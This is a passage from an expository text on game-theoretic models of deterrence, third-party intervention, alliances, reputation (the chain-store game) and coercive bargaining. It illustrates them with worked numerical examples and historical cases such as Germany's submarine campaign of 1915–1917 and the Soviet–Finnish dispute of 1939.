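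Larger stakes might bring outsiders in for several reasons. Shirkey argues that wars with larger aims create both threats and opportunities for states outside the fighting. He expects such aims especially in wars caused by *commitment problems*, where one side cannot trust the other to keep to a settlement later. *Optimal Sanctions* (2023) models a different worry, that victory makes an attacker more confident and therefore more demanding towards everyone else. In the model, the harm to the third party grows faster as the attacker's confidence rises. The paper cites the Crimean War and the Munich conference of 1938 as cases where concern about a country's future aggressiveness mattered. How the attacker's present strength affects outsiders' willingness to act is a separate problem.

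If outsiders mostly change the terms of settlements, the number of wars is a poor measure of their influence. *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (2003) uses this reasoning to explain why weak ethnic minorities rebel against their governments about as often as strong ones. In its bargaining model, a minority's power, including its access to outside help, affects how the state treats it. A government can offer better terms to a minority it expects foreigners to support, while a minority without such support accepts worse terms, so the two minorities need not rebel at different rates.

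### When the agent doesn't know who will join

An agent can seldom be sure how much it may take before others intervene. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it seizes a share *x* of something worth 1, that outsiders intervene with probability *x*, and that intervention costs it *L* times *x*. In the terms of the deterrence condition, *d* is 1, *r* is *x*, and the loss grows with the size of the seizure. On average the agent earns

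*x* − *Lx*².

A very small seizure brings almost no expected loss, because outsiders rarely intervene and do little damage when they do. Taking more raises both the chance of intervention and the damage it does. The agent stops when the expected loss from taking slightly more equals the gain, which happens at *x* = 1/(2*L*). If *L* is 2, the agent takes a quarter, gains one eighth on average and accepts a 25% risk of intervention. If *L* is 0.5 or less, it takes everything.

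The agent takes less than everything because outsiders are more likely to intervene the more it takes. If the probability of intervention were 25% however much it took, an agent facing an *L* of 2 would expect to lose half of whatever it seized and keep the other half, so it would seize everything.

A graded response can restrain even an agent that is overwhelmingly stronger in the sense defined earlier. If *L* is 0.8, seizing everything is profitable even when intervention is certain, because the agent gains 1 and loses 0.8. But seizing five eighths gains it about 0.31 on average, compared with 0.2 for seizing everything, so it leaves the target three eighths.

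A graded response is weak against an agent that makes repeated seizures. If the agent takes a quarter of the target's remaining territory each time, and outsiders judge each seizure separately, the target will have lost more than two thirds of its territory after four rounds. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape deterrence theory, called this salami tactics. To prevent it, outsiders have to add up past seizures when they decide whether to intervene.

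### Valuable prizes attract protectors as well as attackers

An oil field makes a target more tempting to rob, but it also gives outsiders more reason to protect the target. Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin (2025), in *Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict*, examine how these effects combine. In the simplest version of their model, an aggressor may attack the holder of a resource worth *v*. A powerful third party has access to the resource and loses that access if the aggressor wins. The aggressor wins with probability *p* if the third party stays out and always loses if it intervenes.

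War would cost the aggressor and the third party different amounts, each drawn at random between 0 and *M*. Both know the two costs before they act. The third party intervenes if its cost is below *pv*, the amount it expects to lose by staying out. The aggressor attacks only if its own cost is below *pv* and the third party's cost is above it. For values of *v* up to *M*/*p*, the probability of war is therefore

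(*pv*/*M*) × (1 − *pv*/*M*).

The first factor is the chance that the aggressor finds the prize worth fighting for, and the second is the chance that the third party does not. With *p* = 0.5 and *M* = 10, the probability of war is 16% for a resource worth 4, peaks at 25% for one worth 10, and falls to 16% again for one worth 16. There is no war over a resource worth 20 or more, because the third party would always intervene.

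In this explanation, the prospect of intervention restrains the aggressor even though no one intervenes, because the aggressor knows the third party's cost of intervening and attacks only when the third party will stay out. A historian would therefore find that outsiders stayed out of every resulting war, just as chroniclers had no embargo to record when the threat of one succeeded.

The result depends on how much the third party wants the resource. In the full model, wealth also makes the resource holder stronger, which reduces its need for help, and the third party may side with the aggressor instead. Conflict still rises and then falls with the value of the resource if the third party's interest grows faster than the holder's military strength. Battiston and colleagues think this condition is easier to meet when intervention gets the third party better terms of access. They use the model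 to interpret Collier and Hoeffler's earlier finding that the risk of civil war was highest at intermediate levels of dependence on primary-commodity exports. That pattern is weaker evidence for outside protection than it looks, because Collier and Hoeffler had suggested that very rich states could afford better security.

If outsiders protect what they want for themselves, the prospect of intervention does little for a target that has nothing they value. A protector that badly wants the prize can also be a problem for the target, because it may demand better terms in return for its help.

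### Alliances as costly signals

An outsider's willingness to fight restrains an aggressor only if the aggressor expects it to fight. Announcing support may not be enough, since an outsider with no intention of fighting could make the same announcement. An alliance treaty is more convincing if it makes inaction damaging to the outsider. In the earlier example, war was worth −4 to the outsider and backing down −3, so its threat was not credible. If a treaty means that backing down would lose it 5 in reputation, it will prefer to fight. The aggressor should then expect it to do so, even though the treaty has not made it stronger or given it a greater interest in the target.

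Other signals, such as joint planning, shared bases and troops stationed abroad, cost money from the start, and an insincere ally would rather save that money. They also make the alliance more effective in war, so they can increase both *r* and *L*.

A third party's statement of support can sometimes inform an adversary even if the third party gives up nothing by making it. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, finds that this requires the commitment to raise the risk of conflict by emboldening the protected state more than it lowers that risk by deterring the adversary. If a statement of support could only prevent war, every third party that wanted peace would make one, and the adversary would learn nothing from it. The risk of encouraging the protected state to fight gives insincere supporters a reason to keep quiet, so a third party that does declare support is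 more likely to mean it.

### Emboldened targets

An old objection to alliances is that support encourages the protected state to take risks. Economists call it *moral hazard* when insured people take less care because someone else will pay for their losses. A protected state might likewise provoke its neighbour or refuse a compromise it would otherwise have accepted.

Extra help from a protector can turn a peaceful concession into a war, as a change to the first illustration shows. With a protector certain to fight, the agent demanded 0.4 and the target conceded it. Suppose the protector also agrees to pay half the target's war costs, reducing them to 0.1. The target now refuses any demand above 0.2. The agent could settle for 0.2, but war for the whole territory is still worth 0.3 to it, so it attacks. Similarly, in the model that Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2020) present in *Third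 Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, humanitarian interventions that make war less destructive for everyone make conflict more likely.

Fang, Johnson and Leeds answered the moral-hazard argument in *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014). They argued that an ally that wants to avoid war can urge the target to accept a demand, and that a target that depends on the alliance has a reason to listen, because refusing against the ally's wishes may lose it support in this crisis or a later one. An ally can therefore restrain the state it protects as well as the attacker.

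Which effect dominates depends on whether the protector's help is conditional. A protector that promises to defend the target whatever it does has little influence over the target's behaviour. Leaving room for judgement gives the protector more influence, but the aggressor may then doubt that help will come. Yuen's result suggests that this dilemma is less severe than it seems, because even with unconditional help the target can be better off conceding a moderate demand, as long as it would still bear enough of the losses from war.

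### What studies of defence pacts have found

If expected intervention restrains strong states, states with allies should be attacked less often. This is hard to test because states don't form alliances at random. States that expect an attack have more reason to seek allies, which makes alliances seem to attract attacks. Potential allies may also prefer partners they are unlikely to have to defend, and alliances would then get credit for preventing attacks that were unlikely anyway.

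In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, Leeds (2003) sorted alliances by what their members had promised. Her data covered disputes between 1816 and 1944 in which a state threatened, displayed or used military force. Challengers were less likely to start a dispute when the target had an ally committed to defending it. They were more likely to start one when another state had promised them offensive support or an outside power had promised to stay neutral. Earlier studies that pooled all alliances had mixed these opposite effects. The neutrality finding is especially relevant here because a neutrality pact directly lowers *r*. Germany, for example, signed one with the Soviet Union on 23 August 1939 and invaded Poland nine days later.

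Johnson and Leeds extended the work to defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001. According to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a press release about their article, countries with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second result counts against the idea that protection makes states generally aggressive, but it does not show whether protected states resist demands more stubbornly.

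The type of alliance also seems to matter. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes another study by Leeds and co-authors, which covered disputes between 1816 and 2000. A state whose alliance required close military coordination in peacetime was 23% less likely to be the target of a dispute than one whose alliance required little. This finding fits the theory of costly signals, but the study compares two kinds of allied states, so it does not measure how much safer an ally makes a state that had none. It also does not isolate cases where the attacker was far stronger than its target.

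Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, instead compared how often conflict occurred before and after an alliance formed. Each observation in their data covers ten years, with a possible alliance in the fifth. They concluded that defensive alliances do not generally deter conflict and may provoke it. *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), a review of the study in Chicago Policy Review, therefore advised policymakers to judge alliances by benefits other than deterrence.

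A before-and-after comparison usefully compares each case with its own past. But if a state forms an alliance because a crisis is coming, conflict may rise afterwards even if the alliance prevented something worse. In their reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson found that the deterrent effect survived many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues had made to the research design. They argued that the change that did matter suited a different theory, *steps to war*, in which forming alliances is one of the ways rivals gradually escalate.

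*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* offers a possible way to reconcile these findings. It uses a formal model to identify which cases can distinguish provocation from deterrence, and argues that both sides of the debate had included cases that belonged in neither test. Its reanalysis of both datasets suggests that alliances provoke only when the opposing states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. This is plausible, since an alliance against an old enemy is no surprise, while one against a state that had shown no hostility may look like preparation for an attack. But the result depends on dividing existing data into smaller groups, and the paper's summary calls the evidence suggestive.

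An alliance can look ineffective in a crisis because it has already deterred most challengers. Suppose 100 states want to threaten a target that has no ally. All of them do, an outsider objects, 80 back down, and the other 20 attack. If the target instead has a firm alliance, only the ten most determined states threaten it, and eight of them attack. The share of crises in which deterrence succeeds is then 20% rather than 80%, even though the number of attacks has fallen from 20 to eight.

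This *selection effect* may explain why Huth and Russett found in 1984 that deterrence was more likely to fail when the defender had an alliance with the threatened state. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) reports the same surprising result. It studies crises in which an attacker had already threatened a state and a defender had replied with its own threat. Its statistical model follows the order of moves in a crisis, with the attacker weighing the chance that the defender will fight, and correctly predicts over 96% of the attackers' choices in the data. But the model starts only after these first threats, because Signorino and Tarar lacked the data to model the earlier decision to begin a crisis.

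Their model also shows why counting wars can mislead. War requires the attacker to attack and the defender to fight, so its probability is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the defender responds by fighting. If the attacker attacks half the time and the defender fights 10% of the time, war follows in 5% of cases. If a stronger commitment makes the defender fight 50% of the time and the attacker attack only 30% of the time, war follows in 15% of cases, although attacks are rarer. If the defender were almost certain to fight, both attacks and wars could become less common. A partly convincing commitment may therefore be the most dangerous kind for everyone except the target, which is attacked less often.

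### Germany and the neutral United States, 1915–1917

Outsiders can also limit how a state fights a war that has already begun. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* (2018) argues that states kill fewer civilians when they expect third parties to punish them, especially when their allies and trading partners have ratified treaties against such killing. In one well-documented case, an outsider's threat restrained Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War for a time and then failed.

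In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, where its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships and might not spare the people on board. It warned that neutral ships might be hit by mistake. The United States, then neutral, answered that it would hold Germany accountable for any American lives or ships lost. In May a submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. After another sinking that August, Germany promised to spare passenger liners that did not flee or resist.

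On 24 March 1916 a submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, a French Channel ferry, killing at least 50 people and injuring several Americans. President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations unless Germany stopped attacking merchant and passenger ships in this way. He told Congress of the ultimatum in person, which made it harder for him to back down. On 4 May Germany gave the *Sussex* pledge, promising that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning them and saving those on board, unless a ship tried to escape or resisted. Germany reserved the right to reconsider if the United States did not make Britain respect maritime law too.

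The pledge resembles the moderated demands in Werner's theory. Germany kept attacking trade but reduced its campaign to a level that the United States would tolerate. By late 1916 its submarines were sinking over 300,000 tons of shipping a month, often after letting the crews board lifeboats.

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German Admiralty Staff, argued for dropping this restraint in a memorandum of 22 December 1916. He estimated that Britain depended on 10.75 million tons of shipping, 3 million of it neutral. He expected unrestricted attacks to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and to frighten away at least two fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million tons. Britain would lose about 39% of its shipping. Poor harvests had made it dependent on grain from distant countries, and he predicted that it would have to make peace within five months. A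 campaign beginning on 1 February could end the war before the next harvest.

He acknowledged that war with the United States was a serious matter and that Germany should try to avoid it, but he did not think fear of it should prevent the campaign. He argued that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in significant numbers without ships, and that American money could not replace sunken cargoes. On 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders met at Pless in Silesia. The army command supported the navy, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg gave up his long resistance, and the Kaiser ordered unrestricted submarine warfare from 1 February.

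The tonnage forecast was accurate. World shipping losses averaged more than 600,000 tons a month between February and June and exceeded 850,000 in April. But the prediction about Britain was wrong. Most neutral ships kept sailing, the British government controlled food and shipping more tightly, and farmers ploughed up grassland for grain. From May the navy increasingly grouped merchant ships into escorted convoys, which were harder for submarines to locate and attack.

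The United States broke off relations with Germany on 3 February, but Wilson waited to see whether Germany would carry out its threat before going to war. On 1 March American newspapers published a telegram in which the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, had proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States went to war. In mid-March submarines sank three American ships within a few days, and on 6 April Congress declared war. The United States was acting partly in self-defence, not as a disinterested outsider, because Germany was killing its citizens and had offered Mexico help in recovering lost territory.

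Germany's leaders mainly erred by underestimating *L*, the loss that retaliation would cause, because they expected the war to end before an American army could arrive. The same mistake made them overestimate *g*, the gain from the campaign. They had announced the campaign, so *d* was 1, and they knew that American entry was likely, so they did not seriously underestimate *r*.

A hypothetical example shows how the effect of the American threat depended on whether Germany expected a quick victory. Suppose Germany would gain 100 from defeating Britain and lose 100 from American participation if the war lasted long enough for American forces to matter. If Berlin believes the campaign has an 80% chance of quick success, it expects a gain of 80 and a loss of 20, so it attacks. If the true chance is 10%, the expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 90. Making the American threat completely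 certain would not have changed Berlin's decision, because Berlin already accepted that the Americans might fight but doubted that their fighting would matter in time.

Holding back had also become more harmful to Germany, which was short of food and faced a long war against enemies with greater resources. Holtzendorff warned that it must not let the war continue beyond the autumn of 1917. In the condition for restraint, this raised *s*, the loss from holding back. The navy also had more submarines than in the spring of 1916. The American threat that had produced the *Sussex* pledge was no weaker in January 1917, but Germany's leaders now expected to gain more by defying it and thought that restraint would hurt them more.

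They also undervalued American neutrality. Britain was running short of dollars and of securities to offer as collateral for American supplies. In November 1916 the Federal Reserve Board had publicly warned American banks and investors about lending more to foreign governments. Once the United States entered the war, its Treasury lent directly to the Allies. It also seized German ships sheltering in American ports, including the liner *Vaterland*, and used them to carry troops.

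Germany was the strong agent in an encounter between a submarine and an unarmed merchant ship, because the submarine could sink the ship with little risk from its victim. But Germany was not overwhelmingly stronger in the sense defined earlier, because outsiders could still make it lose far more than the campaign was worth. About two million American soldiers had reached France by the armistice in November 1918.

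## When reputation rewards aggression and when it rewards restraint

Models of a single crisis leave out what observers learn from it. Outsiders can use a strong agent's behaviour in one dispute to predict its behaviour in the next, so the agent may fight over something worth little in itself. The Athenians, for example, worried that sparing Melos would make them look weak. Economists worked out much of the theory by studying companies that start costly price wars to frighten off competitors.

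### The chain-store game

Suppose a company has a monopoly in several towns, and in each town one local firm is considering opening a rival shop. The firms decide one after another, and each knows what happened to the earlier ones. When a firm enters, the monopolist can give way and share the market, or fight a price war that hurts them both. The economist Reinhard Selten described this game in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) uses the following payoffs, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1.

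| What happens in a town | Local firm gets | Monopolist gets |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 0 | *a* |
| The firm enters and the monopolist gives way | *b* | 0 |
| The firm enters and the monopolist fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

With any finite number of towns, *backward induction*, or reasoning from the last town back to the first, implies that every firm enters and the monopolist never fights. In the last town there is nobody left to scare off, so the monopolist gives way, and the last firm, expecting this, enters. Nothing that happens in the second-to-last town can change that outcome, so the monopolist has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies to every earlier town, including the first, where fighting to scare off the other firms seems obviously worthwhile.

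This is a paradox because real companies do fight early entrants and seem to have good reason to. Rosenthal (1981) proposed in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* that each player should estimate how likely every later move is and choose accordingly. A monopolist that expects a price war to discourage later entrants would then start one. Kreps and Wilson object that this approach assumes the entrants' reaction instead of explaining it.

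### How a small doubt makes fighting pay

Their solution is to drop the assumption that entrants know exactly what the monopolist wants. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached the same solution that year. Suppose entrants see a small chance *p* that the monopolist is *tough*, meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market and will always fight. An ordinary monopolist would rather give way, but it can imitate a tough one by fighting. If it gives way even once, entrants learn that it is ordinary, and every remaining firm enters.

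On average, a firm that enters gains *b* minus the probability of a price war, so it stays out if it thinks that probability is greater than *b*. In the last town only a tough monopolist would fight, so the last firm stays out if *p* is greater than *b*.

The second-to-last firm is more likely to be fought, because an ordinary monopolist might fight it to deter the last one. Suppose *p* is less than *b*. If an ordinary monopolist always fought, the last firm would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a single fight would convince the last firm that the monopolist was tough and keep it out, so an ordinary monopolist would want to fight. In equilibrium, an ordinary monopolist fights just often enough that a fight raises the last firm's belief that the monopolist is tough from *p* to exactly *b*. The last firm is then indifferent about entering, and it stays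 out with probability 1/*a*. This gives the monopolist an expected reward of 1, equal to the cost of the fight.

By Bayes' rule, a fight raises the belief from *p* to *b* only if the total chance of a fight is *p*/*b*. The second-to-last firm therefore stays out if *p*/*b* is greater than *b*, or in other words if *p* is greater than *b*². Each earlier firm adds another factor of *b*. With *n* firms left, including the one about to decide, that firm stays out if

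*p* > *b*ⁿ.

If *b* is 0.5 and the firms think there is a 1% chance that the monopolist is tough, they stay out while seven or more of them remain, because 0.5⁷ (about 0.8%) is below 1% and 0.5⁶ (about 1.6%) is above it. The first 14 firms therefore stay out in a chain of 20 towns, and the first 194 in a chain of 200. Even a 0.1% chance keeps firms out while ten or more remain.

The early firms stay out without having seen a single fight, because they know that even an ordinary monopolist would fight them. Kreps and Wilson point out that this result can hold even if every firm knows that the monopolist is ordinary, provided they are unsure whether the others know it too. Milgrom and Roberts modelled this case formally and also allowed for a range of monopolist types instead of just two.

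An ordinary monopolist fights to build a reputation only if it is patient enough. Fighting costs it 1 now, and the most it can gain is *a* in every later period. With a discount factor δ, those later gains are worth more than 1 only if δ is greater than 1/(*a* + 1), which is one third when *a* is 2. Below that level, the monopolist gives way to the first entrant, and firms stay out only if *p* is greater than *b*.

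For reputation to reward aggression, observers must also read a fight as a sign of toughness. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium with two potential entrants in which the second takes a fight as evidence of weakness and enters after seeing one, so even a tough monopolist gives way to the first. They exclude this equilibrium as implausible, but the mathematics alone doesn't rule it out, so their result rests partly on an assumption about how people interpret aggression.

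### Outsiders as challengers

The local firms can also represent outsiders who decide, one at a time, whether to defend a strong agent's victims. The agent earns *a* in a period when nobody interferes and loses 1 if it fights a defender. A reputation for resolve lowers *r*, the chance of retaliation in the deterrence condition. If *b* is 0.5 and a hundred possible defenders believe there is a 1% chance that the agent enjoys fighting, the first 94 do not help the victims, even though the agent would rather back down than fight any one of them.

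In this model the outsiders never act together, and each meets the agent only once, so none of them gains by being known as stubborn. Kreps and Wilson also study a single opponent who faces the agent repeatedly and may itself be tough, meaning that it profits from a challenge even if the agent fights. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, so they keep fighting in the hope that the other will quit first, even if both are ordinary and lose every round.

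Such a contest can be balanced even when the two sides have unequal reputations. In a continuous-time version with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, it is balanced when the probability that the outsider is tough is the square root of the probability that the agent is. If the agent has a 1% chance of being tough, the outsider needs a 10% chance, because the agent has more to gain from winning. An ordinary outsider with a weaker reputation than that expects to gain nothing and may give up at once.

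The outcome is different if the agent faces a series of outsiders, all alike, once each. If the first outsider is ordinary, it nearly always stays out. The agent will probably fight the first few who challenge it, to discourage the others from pretending to be tough. A permanent organisation such as the Hansa should therefore be harder to intimidate than a succession of unconnected merchants, because it can profit later from having stood firm.

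### The commitment that pays best

In the chain-store game, the chain store benefits from looking aggressive because toughness is the only unusual trait that the entrants consider possible. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could produce almost any result by choosing which small doubt the players have, and they wrote that game theory could not help with that choice.

Fudenberg and Levine gave part of the answer in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). They considered a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows what the player did before. Suppose the player could publicly and permanently commit to whichever action would benefit it most once its opponents chose their own best responses. Fudenberg and Levine proved that if the opponents think there is any chance, however small, that the player really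 is committed to that action, then a sufficiently patient player does almost as well as it would with that commitment, or better, in every equilibrium.

In a trading game, the best commitment may be to honesty. Suppose an outsider sends the agent a large or a small shipment each period. An honest agent earns 2 from a large shipment and nothing from a small one, while a dishonest agent earns 3 and 1. Outsiders send large shipments only if they think honesty is at least 50% likely. If the agent and an outsider met only once, the agent would cheat, the outsider would expect this and send a small shipment, and the agent would earn 1. If outsiders could rely on the agent's honesty, it would earn 2.

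Now suppose outsiders see a 1% chance that the agent is bound to be honest. An outsider sends a small shipment only if it thinks honest treatment is less than 50% likely. If the agent is honest anyway, outsiders' belief that it is bound to be honest at least doubles. Six doublings raise that belief from 1% to 64%, after which outsiders send large shipments. An agent that is always honest will therefore receive at most six small shipments in any equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning nothing for six periods and 2 in every later period averages 1.88. With a discount factor of 0.8, it averages only 0.52, and the agent would do better to cheat from the start.

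The same calculation applies to the chain-store game with *b* = 0.5, where a monopolist that always fights will face at most six entrants. The theorem itself therefore favours neither aggression nor restraint. A patient agent gains from a reputation for fighting if it mainly wants outsiders to stay away, and from a reputation for honesty if it mainly wants them to come. Edward I wanted foreign merchants to bring their goods to England, so he had little use for a reputation like that of a monopolist that starts price wars.

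Many strong agents want to deter intervention and also attract trade. They can try to become known for following a rule, such as fighting anyone who intervenes and dealing fairly with anyone who trades. If observers don't distinguish the two cases, the agent has to choose between brutality and restraint. Suppose brutality saves it 3 a period by keeping defenders away but loses it 5 in trade. Restraint is then the better choice, but if the agent becomes more self-sufficient and would lose only 2 in trade, it does better by being brutal.

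A reputation for honesty can also be harder to start than one for toughness. In the trading game, outsiders always send something, so the agent can show that it is honest. If outsiders refuse to deal with it, they never find out whether it is. An agent that wants to seem tough doesn't have this problem, because outsiders who never test it are already doing what it wants.

### Fighting uses up the means to fight

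In the chain-store game, fighting a price war does not reduce the monopolist's ability to fight the next one. Treisman objects in *Rational Appeasement* that states have limited armies and money, so fighting one challenger to look resolute can leave them too weak to deter the next.

His model has one central power and two challengers who decide in turn. A challenger can pay the power an amount *t* or refuse. If it refuses, the power can accept the refusal or fight. Both sides lose *k* in a fight, and only a strong power can then take *t* by force. The challengers believe the power is strong with probability π. In the version with limited resources, a strong power that has already fought once takes only *t*/α in a second fight, where α is greater than 1.

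Suppose *t* is 1.5, *k* is 1, π is 0.8 and α is 2. If fighting didn't drain resources, even a weak power would fight the first challenger to appear strong, and the first challenger, expecting this, would pay. With limited resources, a strong power that has fought once can take only 0.75 in a second fight, at a cost of 1. It would not fight again, and the second challenger knows this and refuses to pay. If the power instead doesn't fight the first challenger, it keeps enough strength to make a profit of 0.5 by fighting the second. The second challenger then pays 1.5, because refusing carries an 80% risk of losing 2.5, an expected loss of 2.

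A weak power can safely do the same, because a strong one would also make the first concession, so observers learn nothing from it. Treisman calls this *appeasement*, meaning a unilateral concession made in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. He finds that appeasement is sometimes the only one of the two strategies that deters the second challenger. This can happen when the stakes are low compared with the cost of fighting, and also within a certain range of high stakes. In his model, appeasement works only if challengers already think the power is more likely to be strong than weak, so this result doesn't apply to the tiny doubts that Kreps and Wilson considered.

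Treisman compares the British Empire with Habsburg Spain. In the 1890s Britain accepted arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana after a threat from the United States, and it later gave way over a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. These concessions freed forces Britain needed elsewhere, including the 300,000 troops in South Africa at the height of the Boer War. France does not seem to have concluded from the Venezuelan dispute that Britain would always yield. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

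Spain's ministers in the 1620s and 1630s thought any loss of prestige would bring down the rest of the empire. The president of the Council of Finance wrote in 1625 that the lack of money was serious but that preserving reputation mattered more. Spain's campaigns in Italy took money from its army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Spain could not prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

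Treisman offers these cases as illustrations, not as tests of his theory. Spain also suffered from plague, drought and economic depression, and Britain later appeased Hitler with disastrous results. His argument fails for an agent that gains more from each victory than it spends, or that is so strong that a fight barely weakens it. For such an agent, α is no greater than about 1, and the chain-store reasoning applies again.

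### Why weak targets refuse strong states

Thomas Schelling called a threat *compellent* if it requires the target to do something or give something up, whereas a deterrent threat only requires the target not to act. Sechser (2010) observes in *Goliath's Curse* that states usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. This suggests that a reputation for resolve is not all that matters, because otherwise the strongest states should find it easiest to get what they demand.

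He attributes many of these failures to the target's own concern for reputation. A small state that gives up a province may expect a demand for another one next year. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats*, which covers 1918 to 2001, offers this argument as one possible reason why compelling a state is harder than deterring it. A state that gives in to a compellent threat may invite further predation, while one that gives in to a deterrent threat only leaves the status quo in place.

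In Sechser's model, a challenger who understands that giving in would hurt the target's reputation can still avoid war by demanding less or offering something in return. Suppose the target holds territory worth 1, a strong challenger would win a war for it with probability 0.8, and war would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 to the challenger and 0.1 to the target, so the target would accept any demand up to 0.9. If giving in would also encourage later demands that cost the target 0.15, it would accept only up to 0.75. A challenger that knows this can demand 0.75 and get more than the 0.7 it expects from war, while one that overlooks the reputation cost demands 0.9 and ends up fighting. Sechser argues that military strength worsens challengers' information about these costs, so strong challengers tend to underestimate them and offer too little compensation.

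Sechser's example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, so he demanded a naval base at Hanko, several islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border on the Karelian isthmus. Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns might give up this or that island. Stalin moderated some demands but did not believe that Finland would dare to fight. Finland refused, and the Soviet army invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of war, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded, but the Soviet Union had lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers.

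The fear of further demands was reasonable. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had agreed to Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

Strong states' threats may also fail because they demand too much, even if they judge their targets correctly on average. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of winning a war over territory worth 1. War would cost half of all targets 0.1 and the other half 0.4, and the agent can't tell which kind it faces. Every target will accept a demand of 0.6, but only those with high war costs will accept 0.9. If war costs the agent 0.3, demanding 0.9 earns it 0.55 on average, so it demands 0.6 instead. If it grows stronger and war costs it only 0.1, demanding 0.9 earns 0.65 on average, so it takes the risk and has to fight half the time. In his bargaining theory, Sechser accordingly expects more powerful states to make riskier demands.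 He also expects threats to succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve, because challengers ask less of them.

Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, used a data set of more than 200 coercive threats to separate the fear of future demands from these other causes. If targets resist to discourage later challenges, they should give in more readily to a challenger that is unlikely to return. He found that challengers with limited ability to make future challenges did succeed more often. Targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project military power over long distances.

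If credibility were all that mattered, threats from a neighbour with a powerful army should work better than threats from a distant state with a weak one, because the neighbour can carry them out more easily. These results suggest otherwise, but they may reflect a selection effect, as in the studies of alliances. If easily frightened neighbours give in before the challenger makes any explicit threat, those who remain in the data will be unusually stubborn. Sechser also acknowledges that the data can't show directly what the targets feared.

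### Why power weakens promises

A target that gives in needs some confidence that the agent will then leave it alone. Suppose a concession would cost it 4 and an attack would cost it 10. The agent will attack with probability *t* if the target refuses and with probability *u* if it complies. Complying is better only if

(*t* − *u*) × 10 > 4.

When *t* is 0.6 and *u* is 0.1, complying reduces the expected damage by 5, so the target complies. If the agent becomes stronger and *t* rises to 0.9 but *u* rises to 0.6, complying reduces the expected damage by only 3 and the target refuses, even though the threat is now more credible. False accusations weaken deterrence in the same way.

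Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power normally makes a state more likely both to fight over a refusal and to come back with another demand, because a stronger state is more likely to win a war. Whether extra power helps a state coerce others depends on which of these probabilities rises more, and their theory doesn't predict this in general.

They use this reasoning to explain why American threats so often fail. In 2002 and 2003 Saddam Hussein had little reason to cooperate if he expected the United States to remove him anyway. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after Muammar Gaddafi had repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not seek regime change. Eight years later the United States joined a military intervention against him, which can't have made such assurances more credible. The political scientist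 Scott Wolford interprets Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 similarly. German leaders had come to believe that the United States would enter the war anyway, so restraint no longer seemed likely to keep it neutral.

There are other explanations of American failures. One is that a dominant power can carry out threats so easily that they are weak evidence of its determination. Another is that threats can stiffen resistance. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) reviews cases in which threats or force seem to have increased the target's resolve, and proposes that the target resisted to protect its reputation and honour. A target with these motives might refuse even a demand it believed would be the last.

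Cebul and colleagues also differ from Sechser on why the target resists. Sechser thinks it fights to discourage later demands, while they think it may expect those demands whatever it does and so see no point in conceding. If Sechser is right, the strong agent can offer to compensate the target for its lost reputation, but if Cebul and colleagues are right, it has to make a believable promise not to demand more.

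An agent that has kept its earlier bargains has a valuable reputation for restraint, which it would lose by breaking the next one. Its record also suggests that its aims are limited. Cebul and colleagues cite Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and then bound Germany by a series of treaties. They credit this policy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades. Bismarck was less restrained with France, from which Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871.

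### An experiment on assurances

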